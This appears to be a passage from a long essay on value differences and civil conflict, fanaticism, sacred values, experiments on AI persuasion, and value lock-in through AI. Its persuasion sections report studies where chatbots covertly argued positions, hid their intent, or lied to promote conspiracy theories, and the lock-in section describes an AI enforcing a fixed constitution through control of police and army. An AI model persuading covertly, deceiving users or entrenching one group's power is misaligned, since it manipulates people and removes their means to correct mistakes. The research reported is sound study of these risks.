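They also distinguished private prizes from public ones. Oil money is a private prize, like the sandwiches, and a small winning group gets more of it per head. Control over religion or law is a public prize, like the television, and people lose more when the winners are very different from them. In their model, the intensity of conflict in a large and cohesive population is roughly λ*P* + (1 − λ)*F*, where λ is the public share of the prize, *P* is polarization weighted by distance (without the factor of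 4) and *F* is fractionalization.

If every group is at a distance of 1 from every other, *P* is 0.25 and *F* is 0.50 for the country of two halves. For the country of ten groups, *P* is 0.09 and *F* is 0.90. If the prize is entirely public, conflict is nearly three times as intense in the country of two halves. If it is entirely private, conflict is nearly twice as intense in the country of ten groups. Conflict is equally intense in both countries when about 71% of the prize is public.

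In data on 138 countries from 1960 to 2008, Esteban and colleagues found that moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile of polarization raised the chance of a conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in a year from about 13% to 29%. The same move in fractionalization raised it from about 12% to 25%. As the model predicts, polarization mattered more in countries where the government had more power to impose its policies, and fractionalization mattered more in those with more oil.

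National averages can't show which groups rebel, or when. Guarnieri (2023), in *Cultural Distance and Ethnic Civil Conflict*, followed 265 ethnic groups in 44 African countries from 1961 to 2017. When power passed from one ethnic group to another, some other groups came under a government whose language was more distant from their own than the previous government's had been. Those groups became more likely to fight for control of the state, while groups whose language was closer to the new government's than to the old one's did not. Greater distance did not make groups more likely to fight over territory.

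In surveys of more than 110,000 people in 28 African countries, Guarnieri also found that people from groups distant from the government were more likely to oppose its policies. Some of this opposition could be anger at favouritism, since governments often spend more on their own people. But distance still predicted conflict, though less strongly, where most spending went on services that all groups shared equally.

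This is some of the best evidence that cultural difference can cause war, because it compares the same groups before and after a change of government. It also shows that who governs matters a great deal, since the groups' languages and customs hadn't changed when the fighting started. If each region ran its own schools and courts, fewer people would have to live under rules made by a distant group, and nobody's values would need to change.

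### Do values divide along ethnic lines?

This evidence would support bringing values closer together only if ethnic groups held very different values. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2017), in *Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity*, tested this with surveys of norms, values and attitudes in 76 countries. Ethnicity helped predict people's answers, but most of the variation was within ethnic groups. Countries with more ethnic diversity did not have more diverse values.

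If a country has two ethnic groups of equal size, and 55% of one and 45% of the other want religious law, group membership accounts for only 1% of the variation in opinion. If the figures were 90% and 10%, it would account for 64%. Opinion is evenly split overall in both cases, but the split closely follows the ethnic line only in the second.

Desmet and colleagues found that civil conflict was worse where ethnicity and values overlapped more. An AI could reduce this overlap without reducing disagreement. In a country evenly divided over religious law, for example, it could help religious people in both ethnic groups find each other, and do the same for secular people. Each ethnic group would then contain allies of the other, though the country would still be evenly divided over religious law.

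Geography may matter in the same way. *Cultural Distance Between Subnational Regions is Associated With Higher Conflict* analyses survey answers from more than 260,000 people in 95 countries in 54,600 different ways. Larger differences in values between regions were consistently associated with a higher risk of civil conflict. Differences between ethnic or religious groups mostly showed no such link, and differences between people with more and less education were often associated with better outcomes. A region that disagrees with the capital can try to secede, but people with the same level of education don't have a territory of their own. Civil wars also cut regions off from each other, though, so fighting may have caused some of the differences.

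### Does ideology make civil wars worse?

In *Rebels with a Cause*, Basedau, Deitch and Zellman (2022) recorded the ideological claims that rebels and governments made in armed conflicts within states from 1946 to 2017, and compared the conflicts' length and intensity. Ideological conflicts lasted longer. During the Cold War, this was especially true of conflicts involving secular ideologies such as communism, and religious ideology has become more important since.

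Basedau and colleagues found little evidence that ideology made the fighting more intense. The best predictor of intensity was whether the rebels were involved in crime. They suggest that ideology keeps people fighting when they might otherwise give up, and that it also attracts foreign sponsors. The superpowers armed many rebels who professed an ideology they favored, so the weapons may have prolonged these wars as much as conviction did. Some rebels may also have adopted an ideology to get weapons.

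A long war can kill a great many people even at moderate intensity. Governments have also killed many millions of people who could not fight back, outside of battles between armed groups.

### Fanaticism in the worst atrocities

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* makes the strongest claim that particular beliefs are to blame for mass killing. Althaus and his co-authors list 116 episodes since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. The ten worst account for 68% of the deaths, and they call fanaticism a major cause of eight of these, including the Taiping Rebellion in China and the atrocities of Hitler, Stalin and Mao. The other two are King Leopold's rule in the Congo, which they attribute mainly to greed, and the First World War, which they attribute mainly to rivalry between great powers.

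Across the whole dataset, the essay attributes 174 million deaths (69%) to fanatical actors and 40 million (16%) to non-fanatical ones, leaving about 15% in neither class. Democracies account for less than 3% of all deaths.

Althaus and his co-authors made these classifications themselves, and say they aren't historians and are unsure about many of them. They counted intentional killing and left out accidental famines and epidemics, because they wanted to know what people with power had chosen to do. The totals therefore depend heavily on which famines under Stalin and Mao count as accidental. They also split the Second World War into three entries, which affects how many of the worst ten count as fanatical. The Atlantic and Arab slave trades each killed more than 15 million people, but mostly before 1800, so neither is in the top ten, where both would have added to the deaths from greed.

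The main finding could hold even if some deaths were misclassified. About 48 million deaths would have to be moved out of the fanatical class before its share fell below half. Reclassifying the Taiping Rebellion alone, with over 20 million dead, would not be enough.

A more serious problem is that the essay's definition of fanaticism partly guarantees the result. The definition includes willingness to use any means, which anyone who has organized the killing of a million people has shown. They have probably also called the victims evil, which is also part of the definition. In a fairer test, someone would classify movements by what they wrote before they took power, without knowing how many people they later killed. The essay does some of this informally, noting that Hitler's *Mein Kampf* and Lenin's early writings already showed the pattern.

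The list also leaves out fanatics who killed nobody. The essay considers hundreds of millions of people fanatical today, and very few of them will ever take part in a massacre. Totalitarian regimes were responsible for almost 80% of the deaths attributed to fanatics, so killing on this scale seems to come from fanatical belief combined with control of a state. One could try to prevent it by keeping fanatics out of power, even if their beliefs didn't change. Althaus and his co-authors reply that the beliefs come first, because people who think much of humanity is evil can't accept a system that gives everyone a vote.

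### Killing in the name of freedom

In 1965 and 1966, the Indonesian army and its civilian allies killed between 500,000 and a million people, many of them communist party members or supposed supporters. The United States encouraged the killings and supplied intelligence. Readers of the essay cited this case to argue that the essay is wrong about where the danger comes from. They said that a confident creed that presents itself as reasonable, universal and kind, as liberalism does, can also lead its believers to accept mass murder.

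Althaus and his co-authors condemn the killings and agree that the United States bears substantial responsibility. They attribute the killings to fanatical anti-communism, which treated the Cold War as a struggle between good and evil that justified any means. They say the American government betrayed liberal principles and had to act in secret because Congress and the public might have objected. The government later declassified many of the documents, so Americans can now read about and condemn what it did. The essay's defenders see this ability to admit mistakes as a central feature of liberal democracy.

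Other readers pointed out that communists defend communism similarly, by saying that Stalin betrayed it. If every massacre committed in the name of freedom is treated as a betrayal of liberalism, no massacre could ever be evidence against liberalism. The low figure for democracies may also understate their responsibility, because deaths are normally attributed to the government that does the killing and not to a foreign government that encouraged it.

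The reply is still partly right, because courts, elections and a free press make it harder for a government to kill its own citizens in large numbers. But American institutions did much less to protect Indonesians, who could not vote in American elections. Liberal values gave American officials reasons to object to the killings, yet they supported the killings anyway. An AI that had persuaded everyone to adopt liberal values therefore could not assume that it had made them safe.

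Cruel beliefs also occur outside religious countries. Althaus and his co-authors asked people in six countries whether humanity should create hell, if it didn't exist, to punish evil people forever. They counted only those who agreed, who also chose "forever" when asked how long the worst people should suffer unbearable pain, and who thought at least 1% of humanity deserved it. This group made up 11–14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. These percentages are based on 1,084 of the 3,082 people surveyed, because the researchers excluded the rest, and respondents faced no consequences for endorsing a hypothetical hell.

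### Killing for agreement

Governments and armed groups sometimes kill people whose values are close to their own. Stalin had Trotskyists shot, though they shared his belief in Marx, revolution and the abolition of private property. The Islamic State killed Muslims whom it considered insufficiently pious. If large differences in values were what made people kill, Trotskyists would have been in less danger than most people in the Soviet Union.

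Many fanatical movements tried to make everyone agree. The leaders of the Taiping Rebellion wanted to cleanse the world of demons and unite it under a new revelation. During the Great Purge, Stalin's police tortured people until they confessed to treason they had not committed, and then executed them. The Khmer Rouge taught Cambodians that its organization could not make mistakes, so no one could have an innocent reason to disagree with it.

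Such projects tend to become more violent as they go on. Members who think the doctrine is obviously true conclude that anyone who still rejects it after years of teaching must be stupid or wicked. Members then try to prove their loyalty by denouncing others, so even a slight difference of opinion becomes dangerous. A society can keep killing its remaining dissenters even when almost everyone agrees.

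Attempts to force agreement explain enough atrocities to count against the assumption that reducing disagreement by any method makes people safer. They don't explain every atrocity. The Nazis did not want to convert the Jews to Nazism, and Leopold's agents in the Congo wanted rubber.

An AI that argued openly and let people refuse would be nothing like Stalin's police. But once a government believes peace depends on agreement, it may come to see the people who still disagree as a threat to peace. Suppose the AI adviser has spent ten years persuading both communities to share the hill, and 95% of households now accept the idea. The adviser would also have the names of the other 5%, and both councils would want those names if someone burned down a shrine.

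### How fanaticism obstructs a settlement

Fanatics who can't force everyone to agree with them may still have to live beside people they hate. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanaticism worsens four of the five causes of war in Fearon and Blattman's bargaining theory.

Fanaticism makes people overconfident, because they think God or history is on their side. In 2014 the Islamic State, with perhaps tens of thousands of fighters and a budget of around $2 billion, took on a coalition backed by the United States, which spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on its armed forces. Fanaticism also rules out compromise over whatever the movement regards as holy.

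Ideology tends to remove checks on leaders, since fanatics who win power nearly always set up a dictatorship. Sometimes the population wants war as much as its leaders do, and then even an election wouldn't restrain those leaders. Tens of thousands of people from more than eighty countries travelled to Syria to join the Islamic State.

Finally, fanatics have trouble making credible promises. If a man thinks his neighbours are evil, they have reason to believe his threats but doubt his offers of friendship. Nazi Germany signed a non-aggression pact with the Soviet Union in 1939 and invaded it less than two years later. Althaus et al. think fanaticism has little effect on the remaining cause, uncertainty about the other side's strength and resolve, except that fanatics may be more willing to take risks.

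These arguments are plausible and supported by examples, but there are also counterexamples. The essay classes North Korea as fanatical, but the country has not invaded the South again since the 1953 armistice, perhaps because it expected to lose.

### What people will accept for something sacred

A *sacred value* is something a person refuses to trade for money or other ordinary goods. If people on both sides hold the same land sacred, bargaining may seem impossible. Psychologists have tested how such people react to different kinds of offer.

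*Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), by Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran, Douglas Medin and Khalil Shikaki, describes experiments with about 600 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, more than 500 Palestinian refugees, and about 700 Palestinian students, roughly half of whom supported Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Nearly half of the settlers said it could never be right to give up part of the land of Israel, whatever the benefit. Most of the refugees felt the same way about giving up their right to return to the homes their families had lost.

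The researchers showed each person one of several imaginary peace deals. In the basic version, the person's own side gave up something important, such as land or the right of return. Another version added a material benefit, such as foreign aid or a promise of peace and prosperity. In a third, the other side also gave up something it held sacred. Settlers, for instance, read that the Palestinians would renounce the right of return.

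People who held the issue sacred were angrier about the deal with the material benefit than about the basic deal, and more supportive of violence against it. The symbolic concession reduced both their anger and their support for violence, even though it brought them no money. People who cared about the issue but didn't regard it as sacred found the deal more acceptable when it included the material benefit.

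The deals were hypothetical, and people who reacted with less anger might still have rejected them. Interviews with leaders followed a similar pattern. Atran and the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked Mousa Abu Marzook, a senior Hamas official, about a peace without the right of return. He refused, and became angry when they mentioned American aid. He said an Israeli apology for 1948 would be important, but only as a beginning.

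For the communities on the hill, an offer of water or grazing land in exchange for better prayer hours could therefore make things worse if it looked like an attempt to buy the shrine. The adviser might do better to suggest that each council first acknowledge the other's dead, or admit that its own people once burned the other's shrine. Both communities could do this and still revere the hill as much as before.

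The adviser can draft an apology, but the councils have to mean it. The apology may be worth very little if people know that the councils asked a machine what would calm their neighbours. The most effective concessions are also the hardest to get, because they require the other side to give up something it holds sacred too.

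## What AI has been shown to do to opinions, hostility and variety of thought

An apology from one council helps only if people in the other community accept it. An AI adviser that talks to those people every day might be able to influence whether they do. Since 2023, researchers have run many experiments on how AI affects people's opinions, their dislike of opponents and the variety of what they write. Most of the persuasion experiments measured views on government policy, and very few measured values.

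### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI systems against some of the most skilled human persuaders they could recruit. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten statements about British policy. They then chatted by text with a partner who argued for the statement, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

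The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the statements, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than the neutral chat did, and AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. When 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, they were still 4.1 points behind it. Among people who initially opposed the statement, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a human.

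The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the factual claims in each conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. How much participants thought a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false.

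This makes it harder to say whether such persuasion is legitimate. The AI gave people reasons, but it made about 37 factual claims per conversation, more than most people can assess in 14 minutes. An adviser might win an argument about the hill in the same way, if the listener agrees because there seems to be so much evidence.

Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In a related experiment, AI persuaded people to give Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than the neutral chat did, and professional canvassers persuaded them to give 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

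In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

### Open and covert persuasion

Researchers in these experiments assigned people to conversations meant to change their minds, but in ordinary life people mostly ask chatbots for other things. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tried to reproduce ordinary use with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

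After eight weeks, the covert arguments had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. If the three groups were about the same size, each had roughly 1,000 people, which makes an effect of 0.034 hard to distinguish from zero.

This is good evidence against the fear that a chatbot could quietly transform people's politics in a couple of months. But the covert chatbot could argue its case only when the subject came up, so some participants may have seen few of its arguments. The open conversation came at the end of the study, so its effect had little time to fade. A change of 1 point could also still decide a close referendum, such as the one in the hypothetical about a campaign hidden in recipes and homework help.

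People may also resist an open campaign once they understand its purpose. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a July 2026 experiment in which 1,500 people in Britain each talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them and to hide that it was doing so. Some participants saw a label based on the European Union's design for marking AI-generated content. Others saw the same label with a quotation from the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for. Disclosing the chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive. So at least part of such chatbots' effect depends on people not knowing their purpose, and that part fails one of the tests of legitimate influence.

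Just knowing that one is talking to a machine may have the opposite effect. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw no point in trying to change it. If the communities treat the adviser this way, they will give it fewer chances to find out that it is wrong.

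There is little sign so far that AI persuasion has had large effects outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had superhuman persuaders, the results should be visible by now. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, suggests that persuasive ability may be hard to turn into real influence. One obstacle is that people must agree to have the conversation. This would be less of a problem for an adviser that both communities already consult than for a stranger's campaign.

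### Beliefs about facts

Much of the hostility on the hill may rest on false beliefs about what the neighbours are planning, and AI can change factual beliefs in either direction. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the AI to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It could substantially raise or lower average belief in the theory, and the truth had no consistent advantage. People who heard the case for the theory rated the AI as more informative than those who heard the case against it did.

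Other results were more encouraging. Large changes of mind were more common when the AI argued against a conspiracy theory than when it argued for one, and later corrections could undo the harm done by arguing for one. Telling the AI to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, refused to promote them in almost every case. An AI adviser that had to tell the truth would therefore be better at calming a false rumour of a massacre than at starting one, but a faction with an unrestricted model could still start one easily.

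### Moral judgments and values

Opinions about tax or immigration can change without any change in what a person cares about. A few experiments have come closer to values.

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave people advice on everyday conflicts between self-interest and helping others. The advice was equally persuasive whether people thought it came from an AI or a human philosopher, even though they trusted the philosopher more. In another of their studies, an AI gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendation. Good reasons made the advice no more persuasive than no reasons, and absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive.

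That seems to conflict with the finding that AI persuades by supplying large amounts of information. The stakes may explain the difference, since people may be happy to take any sensible suggestion about a small everyday dilemma but want arguments when they are defending a political opinion. Still, the result casts some doubt on the hope that an AI will improve people's values by reasoning with them, because people may simply take its advice.

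Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, report larger effects in a much smaller sample. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. For four of the acts, each person then talked with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their rating. For another four, the chatbot talked about other things. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the person had rated the act above the midpoint, and for strictness if they had rated it below.

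The persuasive chatbot in effect pulled ratings towards the middle. Among the 26 people with usable low ratings, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after the conversation and was 4.7 two weeks later. High ratings fell on average from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Ratings of the cases discussed in the neutral conversations barely changed. Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so they probably did not notice that one was trying to persuade them.

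People who give an extreme rating often give a less extreme one the next time, even when nobody has tried to persuade them. Teng and colleagues report that additional checks ruled this out as the explanation for their results. The steady average in the neutral conversations wouldn't be enough to rule it out, because high ratings drifting down and low ratings drifting up would cancel out. The experiment also measured something narrower than the paper's title suggests: verdicts on particular acts. Someone can become more forgiving of the manager without caring any less about fairness.

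*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) did measure values, using a standard questionnaire, based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's work, about how important people consider aims such as achievement, tradition and caring for others. In the experiment, 200 American adults gave advice on real dilemmas, such as whether someone should take a better-paid job in another city when his partner wanted to stay. Three quarters of them first discussed one dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The others read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The researchers had told the models not to recommend anything or promote any value.

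The people who had talked to an AI nevertheless moved towards putting personal interests ahead of social ones. Compared with the people who had only read the summary, they shifted by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, mainly because they gave more weight to achievement and power. The difference had almost disappeared after the next dilemma, which they handled without AI in the same session.

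The participants moved in the same direction without coming to agree. If one person scores 2 and another 4, and both move up by 0.4, they are still 2 points apart. Rahman and colleagues found no sign that people converged on a common ranking of values, although by the end they differed less in how strongly they favoured some values over others. Even if such a shift were permanent and brought people closer together, it wouldn't obviously help peace, because two people who both care more about their own power can end up fighting over the same thing, as Francis and Charles did.

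### How the Habermas Machine finds agreement

An AI can also help people find terms they already partly agree on. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the best-known attempt, the Habermas Machine, in an experiment with 5,734 participants (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

The Machine begins with a small group of people who each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model reads the opinions and drafts many possible group statements, perhaps 32. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how they would rank the drafts. The system then combines the predicted rankings like votes in an election and shows the group the winning draft, or several of the best.

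In the experiment, people ranked the leading drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The Machine used the criticisms to write new drafts and held another simulated election. The group ranked the revised statements, then chose between the original winner and the revised one. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

How the system combines the predicted scores can decide which draft wins. Suppose four members of a five-person group come from one community and the fifth comes from the other. The AI predicts that the four would give draft X 90 out of 100 and the fifth would give it 10. It predicts that all five would give draft Y 70. In a head-to-head vote, X wins by four to one. X also has the higher average, 74 to 70. But if the system judges each draft by its lowest score, Y wins by 70 to 10.

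The Habermas Machine used the Schulze method, a form of ranked voting, which would choose X here. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, point out that designers can change the voting step to give a minority more influence. Designers should probably do so for two communities with a history of violence, as Konya and colleagues did by scoring each statement by its lowest support in any group.

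According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, participants preferred the Machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and found them clearer, more informative and less biased. That preference is modest, but the Machine wrote in seconds what took people several minutes. Its first drafts weighted minority opinions roughly in proportion to their share of the group, and the drafts revised after the round of criticism gave them more than proportional weight.

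Groups were less divided after using the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator. Tessler and colleagues found no such reduction when people shared their opinions without a mediator. When they repeated the experiment with a representative sample of the British public, different groups moved in the same direction on some topics. The quality of the arguments may explain this, but anyone using the Machine would need to check that its statements didn't favour one side.

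The method may also favor vague statements over useful ones, because the Machine searches for whatever people will endorse. Nearly everyone in both communities would endorse "Everyone should be able to pray in safety", but that doesn't settle who opens the gate at dawn.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recounts Volpe's argument that a system built to maximize consensus may conflict with the freedom that makes deliberation worthwhile, and that Habermas himself did not want discussion organized around reaching consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that the choice of goal, training data and voting rule already reflects a view of what deliberation is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, favors using AI to support the human relationships that deliberation involves. People using the Habermas Machine write to a mediator and don't have to speak to each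 other, so two communities might agree on a text without getting better at settling their next dispute.

*Habermolt* (2026) goes further in that direction by letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. It notes that AI has sped up the mediator's work but that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Using representatives could bring many more people into a negotiation, but an agreement between them, like the one in coherent extrapolated volition, is only a prediction of what people would accept.

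### Agreeing with opponents and respecting them

In 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues published an experiment in which 1,574 Americans chatted online about gun control with someone who disagreed with them. In some pairs, an AI suggested more polite or understanding ways for one person to phrase their messages, without changing their point. That person could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. The partners of people who received suggestions rated the conversations more highly and became more willing to respect people on the other side. Neither side changed its views on guns.

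Two years later, Argyle and colleagues (2025) found nearly the reverse. All four kinds of persuasive AI they tested changed people's attitudes compared with a control group. Some people's views became more moderate, but the effects on how much respect and fair treatment they granted their opponents were weaker and inconsistent. Messages tailored to the individual and conversations with the AI were not much more persuasive than a single generic message.

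The two experiments suggest that agreement and mutual respect can change separately. If the adviser wants the communities to treat each other better, helping a shepherd word his complaint may do more good than persuading him that he is wrong about the hill.

People may also resent an argument less when it comes from a machine. In an experiment described in Stanford Graduate School of Business's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, participants felt less animosity towards the other side when they believed an AI had written its message. This could help an AI mediator carry arguments between the councils, though it might not much change how people feel when they next meet.

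### Does less hostility mean less violence?

Several experiments have failed to confirm that people who dislike their opponents less are less willing to hurt them. In 2023, Jan Voelkel and colleagues reported studies of more than 8,000 Americans in which they reduced dislike of the other party, but support for partisan violence and for undemocratic candidates did not fall.

The Strengthening Democracy megastudy, which Voelkel and many colleagues published in 2024, assigned 32,059 Americans to a control group or to one of 25 short treatments, such as videos and quizzes, that academics and campaigners had designed. Nearly all the treatments reduced hostility towards the other party. The most effective showed sympathetic, relatable people who held different political beliefs. Only a few treatments reduced support for partisan violence, and the most effective of these generally corrected false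 beliefs about what the other side thought.

Joseph Mernyk and colleagues found in 2022 that Democrats and Republicans both overestimated how much the other side supported violence, by 245% to 442%. Telling people the true figures reduced their own support for violence by 34% in one experiment, and their willingness to take part in it by 44% in another. Support was still lower about a month later.

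These percentages are reductions from a low starting point. Surveys also tend to exaggerate support for violence, because some people answer carelessly and some questions are vague. The few people who commit violence may not have been in the sample. The experiments therefore show how to make violence less acceptable to ordinary people, which might leave attackers with fewer helpers and admirers, but they don't show that anyone was dissuaded from an attack.

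An adviser may therefore do more to prevent violence by correcting a false fear than by making people like each other. Researchers wrote the corrections in these studies, but Costello and colleagues' results suggest that an AI could deliver them at least as well. The method works only where the fear is exaggerated, because the true figure will not reassure anybody if half of the neighbours do want to burn the shrine.

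### Convergence that nobody chose

Ordinary use of AI may already be making some of what people produce more alike. In an experiment that Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published in 2024, about 300 people wrote very short stories, and some of them could ask an AI for ideas. Readers thought the stories with AI ideas were better, especially when the writer was less creative. But those stories also resembled one another more than the stories written without AI.

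Different language models can give similar answers to the same prompt. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models, 50 times each, to write a metaphor about time. Most of the answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". Switching from one company's model to another's may therefore add less variety than people expect.

The narrowing can also favour one culture. In 2025, Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues studied 118 people from India and the United States who wrote about subjects such as food and festivals, with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions made the two groups' writing more alike, mainly because the Indians wrote more like the Americans. This would be a strange way for an AI that served all of humanity to unite people, since one group does nearly all the changing.

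A writing assistant can change people's opinions as well as their style, though writing in the same style does not mean wanting the same things. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those given an AI assistant that favoured one answer were more likely to argue for that answer and to agree with it in a survey afterwards. In later research reviewed by Rahman and colleagues, most people did not notice such assistants' influence, and warnings did not prevent it. Suggestions that appeared as people typed also changed their attitudes more than the same suggestions in a fixed text.

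If everyone used an assistant with the same bias, their opinions would probably move closer together. If each community used a differently biased assistant, the communities' opinions could move further apart. A council could also keep its people loyal without censoring anything if it could choose the software they used to write letters.

Rahman and colleagues' own experiment gives some reason to doubt that using the same AI quickly makes people more alike. Each model gave very similar replies to everyone who discussed the same dilemma, and participants reused some of its words and ideas in the advice they wrote. Yet the advice of people who had used the same model did not become detectably more alike, perhaps because each person picked out different points. However, each participant had only one conversation. Over years, companies may also train new models on text people wrote with the help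 of old ones, which could reinforce any narrowing.

### Longer periods, armed people and ultimate values

The adviser on the hill would talk to people for decades. Velez and colleagues' experiment lasted eight weeks, and Hackenburg and colleagues took their last measurements at most ten months after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The effect over decades can't be calculated from these results. If the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over ten months at a steady rate, it halved about every three and a half months. With one such conversation a year, almost none of the effect would remain by the next one. With one a month, if the effects simply added up, people would eventually move more than 70 points on a 100-point scale. That is absurd, because they would keep hearing the same arguments, and most would have too little room left on the scale to move that far. The true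 long-term effect is somewhere between these two extremes, but nobody knows how large it is.

The people in these experiments were also mostly paid volunteers who risked nothing by changing their minds. Even Konya and colleagues' participants were civilians who already wanted peace. A fighter may refuse to talk to an AI adviser at all, and if he does decide that his neighbours have a right to a disputed hill, he may lose his friends, income or life.

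Hardly any of the experiments tested the beliefs that people build their lives around. They covered British policy, conspiracy theories, a manager's favouritism and someone else's job offer. A person can change his mind about all of these and still think that God gave the hill to his ancestors. The experiments give little reason to expect that an AI could talk the preacher out of believing that the other shrine is an abomination. They also give little reason to be confident that ten years of daily conversation with an AI would leave his congregation's beliefs unchanged.

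## Value lock-in and the loss of the means to correct mistakes

Suppose ten years of conversation do change the congregation's beliefs, and both communities come to agree about the hill. Thirty years later, someone realises that the agreement was a serious moral wrong, perhaps because nobody had considered a third group's claim. How bad this is depends on whether anyone still wants to object and whether the people in charge can still change course.

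William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) calls the danger *value lock-in*. He means an event that makes one value system, or one set of them, last for an extremely long time, as Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* explains. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines it more precisely. Before a global lock-in, powerful actors might end up with many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller range and are very unlikely to leave it, even if they are still able to.

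Agreement alone doesn't lock values in. In 221 BC the state of Qin conquered the rest of China and suppressed the schools of thought that competed with its own. The dynasty fell fifteen years later, and one of those schools, Confucianism, became the official philosophy of later dynasties.

### How AI could stop values from changing

Rulers have failed to lock in values permanently because they die, can't fully control what their successors believe, and can't stop institutions from drifting. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove all three obstacles.

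Following Finnveden and his co-authors, the essay describes how a dominant government might make a constitution permanent. The government would train an AI to understand the constitution and to have no goal except enforcing it. It would give that AI authority over the police and the army, and keep copies in several places so that no single attack could destroy them all. If later versions seemed to drift, the government could load the original to check them, much as American judges could ask Madison and Hamilton what they had meant if they were still alive.

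Rulers might also stop dying. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind into a computer, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Less powerful people might make their own values permanent. A zealot who could edit his own mind might choose to stay certain of his religion whatever evidence he later saw.

Control over the next generation's values could have the same effect. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them. Forethought suggests that moral progress may also depend on new people forming their own views. If parents or governments could choose the values of children, or of artificial minds, they might end this progress without meaning to. A dictator who could design citizens to like him would also have little need to spy on them.

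Lock-in could happen on the hill without such technology. If one AI writes the schoolbooks for both communities, their grandchildren may never hear a good argument for the old views. Once no dissenters remain, nobody has much reason to look for a mistake. The crusade that Pope Innocent III began in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. An AI that persuaded the last dissenters would leave just as few people to argue for their views.

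Securing power for a short time may be enough to start lock-in. A government sure of ten years in office could use that time to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical about value lock-in. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change. Software can also last forever, but in practice it decays. Even Holden Karnofsky, who considers lock-in important, calls his own main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak Point in "Most Important Century"*.

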